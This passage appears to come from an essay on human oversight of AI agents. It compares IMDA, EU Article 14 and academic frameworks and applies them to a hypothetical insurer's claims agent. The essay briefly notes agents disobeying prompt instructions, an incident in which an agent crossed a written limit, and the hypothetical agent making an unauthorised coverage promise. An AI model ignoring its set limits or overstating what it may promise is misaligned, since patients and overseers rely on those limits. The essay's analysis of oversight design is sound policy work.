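| Control in the right place | The person can affect the risk | Designers define the situations the system should handle | Oversight must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | A person approves high-stakes and irreversible actions |
| A capable reviewer | Power, knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions | Authority no greater than ability | Able to understand, interpret and override the system | Training, expertise and short, clear requests |
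| A clear handoff | Warns that a few seconds may be too little | Person and machine agree on who has control | A way to stop the system safely | No action if the approver is unreachable |
| Records | Logs can help people understand the system | Every outcome leads back to identifiable human decisions | Left to other articles of the Act | Each agent has its own identity and logs |
| Responsibility | Requires power, knowledge and self-control | No greater than the person's authority | Not covered | Organisation and overseers both accountable |

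All four are mainly about preventing harm, and none starts from the legal rule that an act might break. A harmless call can still use an illegal voice. IMDA comes closest, because it suggests that a person should approve actions that may trigger liability, but approval doesn't remove the liability. A prerecorded sales call is still unlawful after an employee approves it.

### What a reviewer needs

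Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold. The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work provides only a "pseudo-option". The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see what is going wrong and what would help. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which is difficult for someone who is exhausted or has watched an uneventful screen for hours. Finally, the overseer must want to reduce the risk.

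Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible. If so, a company can't fairly blame reviewers for missing an error when it gave them too little information to spot it. But read literally, the definition also excuses a doctor who never opens the file, since that doctor doesn't know enough about the case either. A better test would be what the reviewer could reasonably have found out. Sterz and colleagues also warn against treating their definition as a blueprint for law.

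A company can undermine the condition about intentions without touching the software, which makes the condition easy to overlook. Sterz and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who must also check an AI system for unfairness. If the manager can only correct an unfair shortlist by inviting candidates who look weaker on paper, the two jobs conflict. They also point out that people who must file a report whenever they override the system may stop overriding it. IMDA suggests asking for a written justification for high-risk actions before the person approves or rejects them. This is better because approving then takes as much work as rejecting.

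Some evidence suggests that a nominal role also affects how people see their own part in events. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. These feelings don't measure how well anyone supervised, but a company that wants alert reviewers should probably not give them a job in which nothing they do matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops about oversight work, recommends stimulating tasks and some autonomy for the same reason. It concedes that good job design cannot stop a reviewer with bad intentions.

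### Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* describes a duty to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. The developer must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or ignore it, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

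The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as facial images. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

Sterz and colleagues, writing shortly before the Act became law, called the list of abilities a loose collection. The stop button is a very specific requirement, while understanding a system's limitations could mean almost anything. The list mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or low motivation, and the system's output but not its input. A reviewer who understands a fraud score but never sees the data behind it could miss a misplaced comma in that data.

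A developer might comply with much of the list in Article 14 by building features that nobody uses. But the article also requires the oversight measures to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and it requires oversight to be effective, a term that courts will have to interpret.

They will have to wait, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new dates, according to the National Law Review, are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention handling claims. An insurer could therefore argue that Article 14 does not apply to an agent that refuses claims.

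### Where the accounts conflict

IMDA holds both the organisation and the people who oversee its agents accountable. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and that nobody's authority should exceed their ability. In their example, a driver has final authority over a self-driving car but cannot use it, because they have lost track of the traffic or are out of practice. The two positions are compatible if the organisation first gives its overseers the ability to do the job. If it doesn't, the second rule is better, because IMDA's could turn an overseer into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

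The accounts also differ over when a person must approve something. Liu and Xu want authority to depend on risk. AI could handle data entry alone and suggest products or moderate content under human supervision, but with a surgical robot it could only assist the human who decides how to use it. IMDA also grades actions by risk, but it includes sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. Read strictly, that would require a person to approve every email an agent sends, yet IMDA also says that continuous oversight of all an agent's work is impractical at scale. The sensible reading is that approval should depend on a message's consequences. A letter refusing surgery needs approval more than an appointment reminder does, even though both are equally hard to unsend, because the letter could deprive someone of an operation.

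### An insurer's agent

Suppose a health insurer in California uses an AI agent to handle claims. The agent phones claimants in a synthetic voice to collect missing information. When it classifies a treatment as unnecessary, it drafts and sends a refusal. The insurer's lawyers are worried, so the company hires a doctor, Ines, to listen silently to some of the calls and click to approve each refusal. There are 120 refusals a day, so in a seven-hour day she has at most three and a half minutes for each.

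#### The refusal

A better review process can solve this problem. California's SB 1120 requires a clinician to consider each patient's circumstances, so compliance depends on what Ines does. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing 120 refusals a day takes 30 hours. The insurer must then employ at least five doctors or send fewer refusals.

The doctors need each patient's records, the treating doctor's recommendation and the relevant wording of the plan. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting reviewers reach their own view before they see the AI's output, because a system's answer tends to draw people's attention to evidence that agrees with it. Ines could therefore read the file before the agent's draft. This takes longer, but the agent still saves her time by collecting the documents.

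The agent should also be unable to send refusals itself. IMDA prefers limits built into the system over instructions in a prompt, which an agent might not follow. The program that posts letters should therefore accept a refusal only after a doctor has released it. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, Bank of Singapore already uses agents to draft memos about where clients' wealth came from, but a human reviewer has to approve them.

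Managers would have to leave the doctors free to disagree with the agent. If Ines's bonus depended on keeping payments down, she would have two conflicting jobs, as the hiring manager did. The insurer should also occasionally plant errors among the drafts to check that she is reading the files.

The agent could still approve straightforward claims by itself. IMDA suggests human approval for payments because they are hard to reverse. But a mistaken payment costs the insurer money, and the insurer chose to use the agent, whereas a mistaken refusal may leave a patient without the treatment.

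#### The voice

The ban on artificial voices applies even though Ines listens silently to the calls, and adding more doctors would not change that. The insurer needs each claimant's consent before the first call and could ask for it in plain words on the claim form. If a claimant says no, a member of staff can phone instead, or the insurer can write. All of these cost less than paying a doctor to listen.

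#### The promise

A claimant named Diego asks during a call whether his plan covers a scan, and the agent says yes. Diego has the scan. Ines then reads his file carefully, finds that the plan excludes the scan, and refuses the claim. Her decision is real, but it doesn't undo what the agent told Diego. Air Canada had to compensate a customer who relied on its chatbot, and the insurer could have to compensate Diego for the same reason.

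The insurer should limit what the agent does on the phone, because reviewing more refusals would not prevent damage that happens before any refusal exists. It could restrict the agent to collecting information, withhold details of people's cover from it, and transfer any question about cover to staff. The agent should also tell callers at the start that it cannot say what the plan will pay for. Callers are less likely to miss this warning than a rule on a separate web page, which did not protect Air Canada from liability.

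None of this guarantees that the agent will never promise anything. A company can completely remove an agent's access to a payment system, but controlling every sentence a language model produces is much harder. IMDA accepts that fixed rules do not suit every risk and that another AI model may sometimes be the best check. The insurer should still expect a few mistaken promises, keep recordings of the calls, and set money aside to honour them.

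#### Handoffs, records and blame

The insurer also has to decide what happens when no doctor is available. IMDA recommends blocking an action by default if the person who should approve it is unreachable. A refusal letter would then not go out, which is better than an unreviewed refusal but leaves the patient waiting. The insurer could pass the claim to a second doctor after two days and pay it if nobody has reviewed it by a fixed deadline. A similar rule should apply to calls. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that a driver may think the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. When Diego asks for a human, the agent should stay on the line until someone confirms they have taken over.

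Each record should show whether the agent, a doctor or another program took a step, and what the doctor could see at the time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want records to link an outcome to earlier decisions, including those about the system's design and use. If the agent drafts too many refusals because a manager changed a setting in March, a reader of the log should be able to trace them to the manager, not only to Ines. Keeping a copy that the insurer cannot alter would help avoid a dispute like the one over Tesla's crash data in *Benavides*.

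Finally, the insurer should agree in writing to pay for wrong refusals and not to recover the money from doctors who made honest mistakes. A medical board could still discipline Ines for signing refusals without reading the files, and it should be able to if she had time to read them.

### Can people do this job at all?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks plans like this expect too much of people. Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms give "a false sense of security" and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. A bad system becomes easier to adopt because a human is supposed to catch its mistakes, and the agency can blame that person for any that get through. In a co-authored article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), he had already said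 that even "meaningful" human involvement is no antidote. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes his remark that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

The experiments give him considerable support. Radiologists followed wrong suggestions, and professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since people have caught automated errors in some studies and researchers are learning what helps them do so. That is a fair reason to keep studying oversight, but it does little to justify relying on a particular reviewer whom nobody has tested.

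Green's alternative is institutional oversight. An agency must first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public must then have a chance to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency goes ahead. This still allows for human reviewers, but it puts the burden of proof on the agency. Institutions can rubber-stamp things too, but they decide once, with the evidence in front of them, instead of 120 times a day.

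His proposal concerns governments, and a private insurer has no electorate, but a regulator could play a similar role. Before the insurer launches the agent, the regulator could ask it to show that doctors catch planted errors at the caseload it intends to give them. If they don't, hiring more doctors to work the same way would not be enough. The insurer would have to redesign the review or let the doctors handle refusals without the agent's drafts.

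### Alternatives to approving every step

Another objection is that approval slows the agent down too much. Baum and colleagues argue that having a person review each of an agent's actions defeats the purpose of using an agent, while a person who looks only at overall patterns may notice harm too late. They are right about most of what the insurer's agent does, such as requesting a missing invoice, which nobody needs to approve. The objection is much weaker for refusals, because SB 1120 requires a clinician's judgement in each case, however inconvenient that is.

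#### Limits set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge should do most of the oversight before the agent starts. That person writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it, and when it must hand a case to a human. The insurer might tell its agent to collect documents, never to discuss cover, to avoid repeated calls to people who are seriously ill, and to transfer anyone who mentions an emergency. Someone then inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions. A manager delegates a project in much the same way, except that a human employee already knows many things nobody wrote down.

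Baum and colleagues want repeated inspection because nobody can think of everything beforehand. They also warn of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation produces impressive documents that change nothing. Writing a limit down doesn't ensure that the agent obeys it, as the replays of the AISI incident showed. For the most serious risks, the agent must be unable to cross the limit, for example because it lacks the necessary permission.

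If nobody can make a system meet these conditions, Baum and colleagues say the organisation should wait to deploy it. Green would also expect an agency to wait if it had no evidence that its oversight works. They disagree about how promising human oversight is, but neither would accept a human reviewer as a remedy for a system that is unfit to use.

#### Review by sample

Dayos, an automation company described in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to answer its staff's IT support requests. Dayos sorted the requests by how much damage a mistake would do, whether the mistake could be undone, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles the easiest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent suggests a fix and an engineer decides. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which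 includes security changes.

This works for passwords because an employee who gets the wrong answer can ask again, but refusals are different. If the insurer sent 1,200 refusals in two weeks and 2% were wrong, it would have wrongly refused 24 patients. A reviewer who checked a random 60 refusals would expect to find about one error, and would have roughly a 30% chance of finding none. Even a reviewer who caught every error in the sample would leave most of the 24 patients without a correction.

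Sampling is better at revealing faults in the system than at protecting each person. The insurer could sensibly use it to check the agent's phone calls, the claims the agent approves, and whether the doctors' own decisions are sound.

#### Liability without an approver

Legislators could also stop requiring a human approver and make the insurer pay for every wrong refusal, even if no one was careless. The insurer could then use doctors, better software or both, and would have no reason to pay people just to click through approvals. A patient would not have to prove what Ines did or didn't read. Britain has a similar rule for injuries caused by self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays first.

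This is attractive when the loss is financial and sure to be noticed, as after a car crash. It works less well for medical claims, where a refusal may leave a patient untreated and cause harm that a later payment cannot repair. A competent human also still has to judge which refusals were wrong.

Contract law already goes some way towards strict liability. If a plan covers a scan, the insurer owes the money no matter how carefully it considered the claim. But this does little to discourage bad refusals when patients don't challenge them, and few people would fight as long as Nick van Terheyden did over $350. Stricter liability would help most if it did not depend on complaints. Legislators could require the insurer to have outside reviewers check a sample of its refusals. If the reviewers found an error, the insurer would have to find and pay every patient it had refused for the same reason,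 without waiting for an appeal.
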